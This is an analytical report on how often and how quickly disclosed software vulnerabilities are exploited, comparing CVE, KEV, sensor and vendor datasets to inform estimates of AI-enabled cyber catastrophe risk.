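# What the history of exploited software vulnerabilities implies for estimates of AI cyber risk

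## From a software flaw to a large-scale attack

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that someone could use to make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private files or running a stranger's code. Researchers and software makers disclose tens of thousands of flaws a year. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) counted 418,263 records on the CVE list, the main public list of flaws, in November 2026. Most of those flaws have no reported use in an attack, but a small number have led to losses in the billions of dollars.

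AI models can now find software flaws and write code to exploit them. How much this adds to the risk of a very large loss depends on what happens between the discovery of a flaw and the damage, which most flaws never cause.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a programmer writes a routine that copies an incoming message into a fixed-size block of memory but forgets to check the message's length. A message that is too long will overwrite the memory next to the block. This flaw, called a buffer overflow, can stay in a product for years before anyone notices it. The finder may be an employee of the software's maker, a university researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service. Who finds the flaw largely determines what happens next, because a finder who wants to use it in an attack has a strong reason to keep it secret.

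A finder who wants the flaw fixed reports it to the maker, who writes a corrected version, called a fix or patch. The flaw also gets an entry on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors the list, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups can gain the right to assign CVE identifiers. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a published record must contain a description and at least one public reference. Making a flaw's details public is called disclosure.

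The standard for listing a flaw is low. The CVE Program's *Terminology* page defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker could exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A crash makes a program unavailable, so the buffer overflow qualifies even if nobody can ever use it to do more than crash the program.

A proof of concept is code that shows someone can trigger the flaw. Here it might be a single oversized message that crashes the program. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to achieve something for the attacker, and it usually takes more work to write. The surplus data must be chosen precisely enough to make the program run the attacker's own instructions, and modern systems deliberately make this hard, for instance by shuffling where things sit in memory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how an attacker targeting a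 web browser first arranges the browser's memory so that the exploit works reliably, then restores it so that the browser keeps running normally. By contrast, exploits for simple flaws in web applications are often only a few lines long. Weaponization, the work of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, can therefore be trivial or require a specialist, depending on the flaw.

A flaw counts as exploited in the wild once somebody has seen an attacker use it against real systems. Treating the existence of exploit code as exploitation distorts the statistics badly. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center, found that one of their data feeds listed published exploit code as observed exploitation, and that this error accounted for 40% of their exploitation dates. When they corrected it, the number of flaws that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure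 fell from 458 to 86.

CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, keeps another. To enter CISA's catalogue, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attacks count, as do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers set up to watch intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept do not count. An entry in the catalogue is therefore evidence that someone made a serious attempt to exploit the flaw, but it does not show whether the attempt caused any losses.

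### Before and after the fix

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit, or could exploit, before its maker has released a fix. An N-day is a flaw that the maker has disclosed and fixed but that remains open on systems without the fix. The patch gap is the time between the release of a fix and its installation on a system. Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns called this gap the "time of exposure" in a 2015 framework, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy adapted. The framework lists nine dates in the life of a flaw, from its introduction to the installation of the fix. The installation date is different for every organization, and organizations do not publish it, so outsiders can only estimate how long the gap lasts.

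Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw. Anyone can compare the new version of a program with the old one, and the part that changed, which is often small, points to the flaw. If the maker does not publish the source code, the comparison has to use the finished program, which takes longer. Defenders make these comparisons too, to check that a fix is complete or to write rules that detect attacks. Once a fix is released, attackers can race to exploit the flaw before users install the fix.

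In May 2017, attackers used an N-day to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on Windows computers and demanded payment. The fix had been available for months, according to Cyber Security Hub's *Global Cyber Attack*, but the victims had not installed it. Defenders effectively stopped WannaCry within 24 hours, but it reached 150 countries, and the modelling firm Cyence estimated its cost at $4 billion.

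WannaCry spread that widely partly because it could pass from one machine to another without anyone clicking on anything, a property that CISA calls wormability. Attackers can also reach many victims through shared software. The insurer Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* gives the example of a flaw in a file-transfer product that thousands of businesses use. One exploit exposes all of them, and the insurer faces all their claims together. An attacker using a flaw that is neither wormable nor in widely shared software may still ruin a company, but has to break into victims more or less one at a time.

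### Discovery, weaponization and triage

AI could help an attacker at several points on this path. The first is discovery, which means finding flaws that nobody has reported, before there is a CVE entry or a fix. The next is triage, which means choosing which flaws deserve effort. An attacker looking at a year's new CVE entries has to guess which flaws are on valuable systems that nobody has patched, and which can be exploited with reasonable effort. After triage comes weaponization, which means turning a known flaw into a usable exploit. Triage comes up again when the attacker picks targets.

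Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovery from weaponization, which are easily confused, and adds that an attacker needs both. An attack does require both, but the attacker does not have to do both. With an N-day, somebody else has already found the flaw and published it. A tool that only writes exploits would therefore be useful at once against publicly known flaws, whereas a tool that only finds flaws leaves its user with the harder work of turning crashes into exploits. Progress can also be uneven across the two. Epoch AI placed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model about seven months ahead of trend in exploit development, with a much less certain gain in discovery.

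Defenders can use all of this. A maker who finds a flaw first can fix it before anyone attacks. Exploits also help defenders check whether a fix works, as CSET points out, and they save time on false alarms, since a report that includes a working exploit is plainly about a real flaw. CSET warns, however, that the maker may block the one attack it has seen and leave the underlying mistake in place. Triage is routine in any organization that cannot install every fix at once, and CISA recommends its catalogue for this purpose.

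Attackers benefit sooner than defenders, though. An attacker can use an exploit on the day it works, while a defender's discovery protects a customer only after the software's maker has written a fix and the customer has installed it. AI can write fixes too, which shortens the first step, but it does much less to speed up installation, which may be delayed because a hospital cannot switch off a machine or a firm has lost track of one it owns.

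### From counts of flaws to expected losses

Much of the evidence about AI and cyber risk consists of counts of the flaws a model found or the exploits it built in a test. Some AI companies' safety rules use similar terms. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition doesn't specify a number of attacks or a sum of money. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model then in development.

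Google DeepMind's threshold, by contrast, turns on the additional harm to expect from attackers who have the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the companies' wording and concluded that one and the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, the level below Critical, without reaching Google DeepMind's. To translate between the two they write the expected harm from one type of attack as

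E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. P is itself a product of several probabilities, because an intruder has to get in, move through the network and reach something valuable, and a failure at any step ends the attack.

An attacker can get in by tricking an employee (phishing) or by exploiting a flaw, so the chance of entry is 1 − (1 − p<sub>phish</sub>)(1 − p<sub>vuln</sub>). With made-up values of 0.3 for phishing and 0.1 for flaws, the chance of entry is 0.37. Doubling the second value, as a better supply of exploits might, raises the chance to 0.44, an increase of less than a fifth. If phishing were useless, the same doubling would double the chance of entry. An attacker with other ways in therefore gains less from a new exploit than the exploit's quality would suggest.

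An estimate that starts from flaws found or exploits built also needs two rates: the share of them that become attacks, and the share of attacks that become disasters. Historically, the first is under 4%, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01* guidance, and lists of the costliest incidents give a starting point for the second. Both are averages over a period when skilled human labour was scarce, and whether AI would raise them depends largely on why they are low. If attackers passed over most flaws because exploits took too much work to write, easier weaponization could raise the first rate a great deal. New exploits would change little if the unused flaws were in obscure products, or if attackers already had as many ways in as they could use. Better triage would matter most if attackers had been overlooking good opportunities among flaws already public. The question is whether help with discovery,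 weaponization or triage should change an estimate of catastrophic risk the most.

### What "catastrophic" means

The term "catastrophe" came to cyber risk from insurance, where it means an event widespread enough to have a significant effect on the market. The United States has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them minor, according to Columbia University's *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026). The term has no agreed definition in cyber risk, as panelists in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Catastrophic Cyber Risk Expert Panel Discussion 4 Report* (2023) acknowledged. They thought its meaning depends on context and on how much risk an organization will tolerate.

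*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts 24 events since 1998 that each caused an economic loss above $800 million in 2025 dollars and had a significant number of victims. A $1 billion threshold would exclude two of them. Deciding whether an event was broad enough involves judgement. The $1.4 billion loss at the credit bureau Equifax met the loss threshold, but The Loop's *Surprising stats* explains that the event was not broad enough to count.

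The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades incidents on a scale like the one for hurricanes, also combines cost with breadth. Its top grade, Category 5, requires a loss above £5 billion and more than 136,000 affected organizations, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion and was rated Category 3, Computer Weekly reported. That loss is far above Johansmeyer's $800 million threshold, but the attack would pass Johansmeyer's other test only if the carmaker's suppliers count as victims.

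AI policy has its own thresholds. California's law on frontier AI developers, as described in the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, applies its threshold to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack qualifies when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which seems to exclude an attack that a criminal personally directs using an AI-written exploit. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anterola and colleagues use an annual total instead, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Ordinary fraud and extortion could add up to that without a single catastrophe.

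From here on, this report uses "catastrophic loss" in Johansmeyer's sense, to mean a single event that costs more than $800 million in 2025 dollars and harms many organizations, mainly because that definition comes with a list of past cases. The list is rough, since many of its loss figures come from popular articles and company blogs, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. It also includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a security company's faulty update and involved no attacker. Even an accurate count of catastrophic losses would therefore overstate how many began with an exploited flaw.

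"Severe harm" is used here in OpenAI's sense, and no incident on the list comes close to it in financial losses. The costliest, the SoBig worm of 2003, is listed at $73 billion after adjusting for inflation. Larger figures come from hypothetical scenarios, such as a 2023 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London in which an attack on the global financial system causes $3.5 trillion in losses over five years. However, the lack of a severe-harm event in the 27-year record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the yearly chance of such an event had been constant, 27 years without one would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every nine years.

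## How many disclosed flaws are ever exploited

Estimates of the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit range from less than 0.5% to about 6%, with CISA's at under 4%. They vary because organizations define exploitation differently, cover different periods, and divide by different totals. Multiplying the number of flaws an AI model finds by a published exploitation rate can therefore give answers that differ more than tenfold, depending on the rate used.

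The highest figure comes from network sensors. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024), produced with FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, reports signs of exploitation for 5.8% of the flaws published by the end of May 2024 (13,807 of 237,687). The share had stayed near 6% for several years. Eight organizations contributed the data, including the equipment makers Cisco and Fortinet and the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs honeypots.

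Catalogues built from reports of attacks give lower figures. Mosk (2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*) combined the CISA and VulnCheck lists and found 5,718 exploited flaws among the 397,187 published by late October 2026. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy counted 3,690 flaws with CVE identifiers, using CISA's list, other public catalogues and individual sightings, some of them Telegram posts. CISA's list alone held 1,766.

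VulnCheck also publishes two rates for shorter periods. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws with 2025 identifiers by the end of 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divided the number of flaws of any age with newly found evidence of exploitation by the number of new CVEs in the same six months. This KEV-to-CVE ratio fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

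| Source | What counts as exploited | Exploited | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute | Any attempt recorded by sensors, up to May 2024 | 13,807 | 237,687 | 5.8% |
| Mosk | On CISA's or VulnCheck's list, up to October 2026 | 5,718 | 397,187 | 1.4% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | In public catalogues or sightings, up to November 2026 | 3,690 | 418,263 | 0.9% |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | On CISA's list alone, up to November 2026 | 1,766 | 418,263 | 0.4% |
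| Condon and colleagues | 2025 identifier, exploited by the end of 2025 | 422 | 40,085 | 1.1% |
| Garrity | Newly exploited in the first half of 2026, any age | 495 | about 35,000 new CVEs | 1.4% |

VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, and the sponsors of the Cyentia study include companies that sell similar products. These companies benefit when customers believe that most flaws can wait, which is a reason to treat their interpretations with care. Mosk, in an academic study, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, at a public response centre, also found low rates, though they relied partly on the same lists.

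### Sensors and curated lists

A sensor inspects network traffic and records an attempt when the traffic matches the pattern of a known attack. It can record an attempt even if the target does not run the vulnerable software. Much of the recorded activity is routine reuse of old exploits. In the Cyentia data, 38% of exploitation attempts involved flaws that had been public for more than ten years.

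A flaw enters a curated catalogue of exploited flaws only after someone notices an attack, works out which flaw the attacker used and publishes the evidence. Few people report another attempt to use a ten-year-old exploit, so sensor networks will detect attempts to exploit many flaws that never reach such a catalogue.

The lists also contain flaws that the sensors miss. The Cyentia Institute found sensor activity for 705 (63%) of the 1,117 flaws on CISA's list at the time. Some of the other 412 were probably used in attacks on a few chosen victims, which a general sensor network is unlikely to catch. Adding the 412 to the sensor total would raise the exploitation rate only from 5.8% to 6.0%, but such an attack can matter more than thousands of failed attempts on random machines.

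CISA's list is short partly because the agency's job is to protect US government networks. Mosk followed flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 and compared groups of vendors. CISA listed 72% of the exploited flaws in products from 13 large US organizations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and Cisco, and 6% of those in Chinese firms' products. Attackers had exploited 1.6% of the Chinese firms' flaws, close to the rate for most other vendors, but many of the affected products were routers and cameras that criminals hijack and link into botnets.

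VulnCheck's own monitoring shows the same gap. The company puts real, vulnerable machines called canaries online and records the attacks on them. According to Garrity, the canaries recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. CISA's catalogue is a reasonable list of urgent repairs for a US agency but a poor measure of how many flaws attackers use.

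### Attacks that nobody records

All of these counts miss attacks that went undetected or that the victim never made public. The number of flaws known to be exploited therefore depends on how many people are looking. Garrity found that 79 organizations were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws rose by about 15% in 2025, and Condon and colleagues attributed part of the rise to new data sources.

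The sensors detected 63% of the exploited flaws on CISA's list, which allows a rough estimate of how many they missed overall. If they detected the same share of all exploited flaws, the true total in May 2024 would have been about 21,900 (13,807 ÷ 0.63), or 9.2% of the flaws published by then.

The calculation wrongly assumes that CISA's entries are typical of exploited flaws. The 9.2% estimate is probably too high if CISA's list has an unusually large share of targeted attacks, because the sensors would then have detected more than 63% of the other exploited flaws. If both methods tend to miss the same stealthy attacks, the estimate is too low. It also leaves out flaws with no CVE entry, including those that attackers have kept secret.

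### One year or a lifetime

VulnCheck's data for 2025 give two different exploitation rates, depending on which flaws are counted. The company found the first evidence of exploitation for 884 flaws that year, equal to 1.8% of the 48,174 CVEs published in 2025. But only 422 of the 884 had 2025 identifiers, or 1.1% of the 40,085 flaws with such identifiers. The other 462 were mostly older flaws that attackers had just started to exploit, or whose exploitation someone had just noticed.

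Such late cases are common. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. When that evidence appeared, 148 of the flaws (30%) had been public for more than a year, and 55 for more than four years.

A same-year rate leaves out these late cases. It also gives a flaw published in January almost a year to be exploited, but one published in December only a few weeks. Statisticians call this problem right-censoring, which means that recent cases have not been observed long enough for slow outcomes to appear. Mosk dealt with it by tracking every flaw for the same length of time and excluding those published too recently. Among flaws published since January 2024, about 0.9% had evidence of exploitation within 60 days of publication and 1.0% within 90 days. Mosk also followed flaws published up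 to March 2026 until October 2026 and found evidence of exploitation for about 1.6% of them across all vendors.

Longer observation therefore raises the rate but closes only a small part of the gap between the catalogue and sensor rates. Most of the gap must come from differences in what the two methods record.

Many of the flaws in the numerator of the KEV-to-CVE ratio were published in earlier years than those in the denominator, so the ratio is not a true probability. It falls when disclosures grow quickly, even if each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before. Suppose attackers eventually exploit 2% of all flaws, half of them in the year of publication and half in the year after. With 50,000 new flaws every year, 1,000 flaws are newly exploited each year and the ratio is 2%. If disclosures then double to 100,000, attackers exploit 1,000 of the new flaws and 500 of the previous year's,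 and the ratio drops to 1.5%. If disclosures stayed at 100,000, it would return to 2% a year later. Growth in disclosures could explain part of the fall from 2.7% to 1.4%.

### A growing number of disclosures

CVE disclosures have grown very fast. The Cyentia study counted just over 30,000 in the 12 months to May 2024, after average growth of 16% a year. VulnCheck counted 48,174 in 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's count for 2026 had reached 100,222 by 13 November. A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning.

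Forecasters did not expect this increase. In February 2026, FIRST's median forecast for the year was 59,427 CVEs. In June it raised the forecast to 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*), and the actual count has since passed that by a wide margin. The forecasters attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no sign that software had become much worse. Cornelißen writes that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers credits AI-assisted searching with most of the growth.

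AI is only one reason the list has grown. WordPress, a program for building websites, has a great many add-ons called plugins, often made by small developers. Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, three security organizations that specialize in WordPress, gained the right to assign CVE identifiers and began doing so on a large scale. The total now includes flaws that might once have had no identifier. A flaw in a plugin with a few hundred users counts as one CVE, the same as a flaw in Windows.

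This change in numbering affects the count of exploited flaws as well as the count of disclosed ones. Garrity links much of the increase in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress plugins, and two of the organizations that assign CVE numbers, Patchstack and Wordfence, also report attacks. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, Patchstack was the first to report exploitation of 70 and Wordfence of another 20. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, accounted for 18% of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws in 2025 and a third in the first half of 2026. Some of the recorded growth in exploitation therefore comes from organizations numbering more flaws in the software of small websites and monitoring more attacks on them.

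Counting how many flaws from each period are exploited soon after publication avoids the mismatch of years. Garrity found that about 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in 2024. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of new CVEs rose 45%, while the number of newly exploited flaws of all ages rose 10%. The share of new CVEs exploited within 31 days fell from roughly 0.8% in the first half of 2025 to under 0.6% a year later.

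At least two explanations could account for why the number of flaws exploited early held steady while the number disclosed rose. Attackers may already have had as many usable flaws as they could handle, so new ones only gave them more to choose from. Or the added flaws may have been in products that few attackers care about. The counts do not show which explanation is right, so they do not establish whether easier weaponization would lead to more attacks.

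The evidence for the second half of 2026 is less reassuring. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's statement that the exploited share has held at about 1.4%, but the total number of disclosed flaws has doubled, so a constant share means more exploited flaws. If the figure is the KEV-to-CVE ratio for the year so far, it implies about 1,400 newly exploited flaws by mid-November, compared with 884 in all of 2025. The figure also matches the share of all CVEs ever published that are on the combined CISA and VulnCheck lists. If that is what it measures, it would be weak evidence about recent months, because that share changes slowly.

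*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 of those disclosed in all of 2025, according to a news story in The Record (Greig, *Google*, 2026). The monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about two thirds. Monthly disclosures doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google, which sells security services, attributes the increase in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days.

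Google's count is much narrower than VulnCheck's, which included 422 flaws for 2025 on a similar same-year basis. Both results could be right if Google's analysts concentrate on more serious attacks, because serious exploitation could grow while the total number of flaws exploited early stays level. The steady 31-day count is good evidence that disclosures and attacks did not rise together up to June 2026, but weak evidence that this will continue.

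### Exploit code, reliable exploits and attacks

Public exploit code exists for many more flaws than attackers are known to have exploited. Condon and colleagues found exploit code or details for 10,480 (26%) of the flaws with 2025 CVE identifiers. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) gives a similar figure, 21.1%, for CVEs in general.

Other counts are far lower. In a 2020 study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, Allen Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs, or 4.2%. Mosk, using four collections of published exploits, found such code for between 2% and 5% of recent flaws, depending on the vendor. Much of the difference probably comes from what each count includes as an exploit. VulnCheck includes descriptions of how to exploit a flaw as well as finished code,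 and about three quarters of the exploits it recorded in 2025 came from the advisories of organizations that issue CVE identifiers.

The quality of this material varies greatly. More than 98% of the exploits that VulnCheck tracked in 2025 were proofs of concept. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) attributed part of that year's growth to AI-generated code, much of which does not work or is fake. VulnCheck's staff try to remove such code. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reported that the staff accepted about 45% of the supposed exploits they reviewed on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, down from about 51% in earlier years. The most common reason for rejection was that the submission contained no exploit, followed by fake AI-generated code.

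A fake exploit can still waste defenders' time. In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw known as React2Shell. The first proof of concept that was said to work never triggered the flaw, but people at many organizations spent time on it, and some copied its contents into their own publications. Real exploits followed quickly, and VulnCheck had counted 236 valid public ones by the end of the month. Because one flaw can have hundreds of exploits, a count of exploits greatly overstates the number of flaws that anyone can use.

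Reliable exploits, which work repeatedly and on different versions of the target, are much rarer. VulnCheck knew of them for 248 of the flaws with 2025 identifiers, or 0.6%. This number partly reflects VulnCheck's choices. About 70% of the reliable exploits that appeared in 2025 were available only privately or in commercial products, and VulnCheck's staff wrote most of the commercial ones. They have a strong incentive to pick flaws that they expect attackers to use. The count also excludes exploits that attackers keep to themselves.

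Attackers exploited 422 of the 2025 flaws, including at least 174 for which VulnCheck knew of no reliable exploit. The numbers therefore don't form a funnel in which attackers use only some of the flaws that have known reliable exploits. For some simple flaws, a proof of concept is all an attacker needs, and in other cases the attacker wrote a private exploit. Ransomware groups, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, used 39 of the 2025 flaws. For a third of those, VulnCheck had found no working public or commercial exploit by January 2026.

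Public exploit code is more common for exploited flaws than for flaws in general. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) reports a public proof of concept for 942 of the 1,186 flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws that were disclosed between January 2019 and September 2025. That is 79%, about three times VulnCheck's figure for all flaws.

If attackers exploit 1% of flaws, and public exploit code exists for 79% of exploited flaws and 26% of all flaws, then attackers exploit about 3% of the flaws with public code (0.79 × 1% ÷ 0.26) and about 0.3% of the others. This tenfold difference overstates the effect of publishing code, because researchers often write a proof of concept after hearing of an attack, and both researchers and attackers prefer widely used products.

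Even so, about 97% of the flaws with public code have no recorded exploitation. For most of them, the lack of a proof of concept cannot be the reason, but the lack of a reliable exploit could be. Roughly 10,000 of the 2025 flaws had some public code or instructions but no reliable exploit known to VulnCheck. These are the flaws where AI help with weaponization could have an immediate effect, if attackers have some use for the affected products.

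### How widely attackers use a flaw

A flaw counts as exploited whether attackers try it on one organization or on thousands. The Cyentia Institute measured how widely flaws were exploited across more than 100,000 organizations worldwide. For half of the exploited flaws, exploitation reached no more than 0.02% of the organizations, or about 20 in every 100,000. Only 9.1% of the flaws reached more than one organization in a hundred, and 4.5% reached more than one in ten. An earlier analysis by the security company Kenna, cited in *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), put the share reaching one in a hundred at 6%.

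Applying the 4.5% to the 13,807 exploited flaws gives about 620, which is 0.26% of all the flaws published by May 2024, or roughly one in 380. VulnCheck used a different method and also found a small number. It listed 50 flaws that were disclosed and exploited in 2025 and also stood out in some other way, such as use by a ransomware group or by at least two named groups of attackers. That is about one for every thousand CVEs published that year.

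Exploitation is uneven over time as well. About 10,000 of the exploited flaws in the Cyentia data showed activity during 2023. When the researchers looked, half of all the exploited flaws had been active within the past week, while a quarter had been quiet for more than a year. The prevalence figures do not distinguish between a flaw that reached one organization in ten through a sudden outbreak and one that did so through years of background attempts. A sudden outbreak is much more dangerous because it can hit many organizations before they install the fix.

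Prevalence also measures attempts, most of which may fail. An old exploit tried on every address on the internet can reach a tenth of all organizations and break into almost none of them, while an attack on a specialized product may reach one in a hundred and succeed at most of those. For estimating losses, the number of successful break-ins and the value of what the attacker reaches matter more than the number of organizations that record an attempt.

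Johansmeyer lists 24 catastrophic losses since 1998, compared with the roughly 620 widely attacked flaws. Some of those losses did not begin with an exploited flaw, and the list covers a longer period than the sensor data. Even if each loss had begun with a different one of the 620 flaws, about 96% of the flaws would have led to no catastrophic loss.

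## How soon exploitation follows disclosure

Published averages of the time to exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation, differ by months even for the same year. For 2025, Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimated a mean of minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Garrity reports a median of 120 days in VulnCheck's data for that year. The website Zero Day Clock gives a median of zero in its *Independent Reproducibility Guide*. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a median of 298 days across exploited flaws of all years, counting only those with exploitation dates after disclosure.

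These figures cover different flaws, and they start and stop the clock at different events. Mandiant reports a mean and the others report medians.

| Series | Flaws covered | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, 2025 | Exploited flaws that its analysts tracked | Release of the fix | First exploitation | Mean | −7 days |
| VulnCheck, 2025 | 884 flaws of any age, newly exploited | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median | 120 days |
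| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 495 flaws of any age, newly exploited | Publication of the CVE entry | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median | 80 days |
| Zero Day Clock, 2025 | 483 exploited flaws with 2025 identifiers | Publication of the CVE entry | Date in a catalogue of exploited flaws | Median | 0 days |
| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, all years | 2,389 flaws with exploitation dates after disclosure | Earliest public record of the flaw | Earliest evidence, usually a catalogue listing | Median | 298 days |

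### How zero-days pull a mean below zero

Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*. It was 5 days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It then fell to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant sells threat intelligence and incident response, and a shrinking interval gives customers a reason to buy both.

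Mandiant measures time to exploitation from the release of the fix, so every zero-day has a negative time and every N-day a positive one. A rising share of zero-days can therefore pull the mean below zero even if attackers get no faster with either kind of flaw. Suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 20 days before the fix and N-days 60 days after it. If 62% of the exploited flaws are zero-days, as in Mandiant's 2021–22 sample, the mean is 0.38 × 60 − 0.62 × 20, or 10.4 days. At 70%, the share in 2023, the mean is 4 days, and at 80% it is −4 days.

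The mean also depends on how quickly software makers respond, since a zero-day's time becomes more negative the longer the software maker takes to release a fix. Seven of the 246 flaws in the 2021–22 sample still had no fix, and Mandiant's analysts stopped counting days for those at the end of the year. Without that cap, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. If the mean covers all 246 flaws, removing the cap would have lowered the total by an average of about 420 days for each of the seven (12 × 246 ÷ 7).

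N-day exploitation may even have slowed while the mean was falling. Attackers exploited 41% of the N-days in the sample for 2020 and early 2021 within weeks of disclosure, but took two months to exploit 44% of those in the 2021–22 sample. The share of zero-days hardly changed, from 61% to 62%, so if N-day exploitation did not speed up, most of the fall in the mean from 44 to 32 days must have come from zero-days that went longer without a fix.

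Attackers exploited N-days sooner in the 2023 sample than in the 2021–22 sample. Of the 93 N-days in 2021–22, they exploited 29 within a month and 23 only after more than six months. Of the 41 in 2023, they exploited 56% within a month and all but two within six months, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* (2024). The newer sample might be missing late cases, so it is fairer to compare only flaws exploited within six months. Among those, the share exploited in the first month rose from 41% (29 of 70) to 59% (23 of 39). Six months is a safe cutoff because *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) announced the results more than nine months after the end of 2023. The samples are small, though, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve.

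The later falls are harder to explain. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The mean first went negative in 2024, when zero-days fell by about a fifth, so a surge in zero-days cannot explain it. Mandiant may have tracked fewer N-days that year, attackers may have exploited them sooner, or software makers may have taken longer to fix zero-days. Kutscher does not say how many flaws the minus 7 figure is based on, or what share of them were zero-days.

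### A lower median with fewer early cases

VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that this share was 23.6% in 2024, so 2025 may have been an unusual year.

The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell even though a smaller share of the flaws had such evidence by publication day, because a larger share gained it in the next few months. In 2025, 28.9% of the flaws had evidence of exploitation by publication day, and about 21% more had it within the next 120 days, bringing the total to half. In the first half of 2026, about 23% had it by publication day, but it took only 80 days for another 27% or so to bring the total to half.

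Part of the change could come from the growth in disclosures. VulnCheck's sample includes flaws of any age, so when the number of new flaws jumps, the newly exploited ones will be younger on average, even if attackers are no quicker. In the earlier example of disclosures doubling to 100,000, the share of newly exploited flaws in their first year rises from half to two thirds. However, more disclosures should also have raised the number of flaws exploited within 31 days, which stayed at about 200.

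The drop in the median from 120 to 80 days may also involve very few flaws. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 248 had evidence of exploitation within 80 days of disclosure, and 148 had none until more than a year after. That leaves about 100 flaws over the roughly nine months between day 80 and the one-year mark, or about one every three days. If they were evenly spaced, moving just 14 flaws from the early group to the late one would have put the median back at 120 days. The spacing was probably tighter near day 80, so the real number is somewhat higher, but still only a few percent of the sample.

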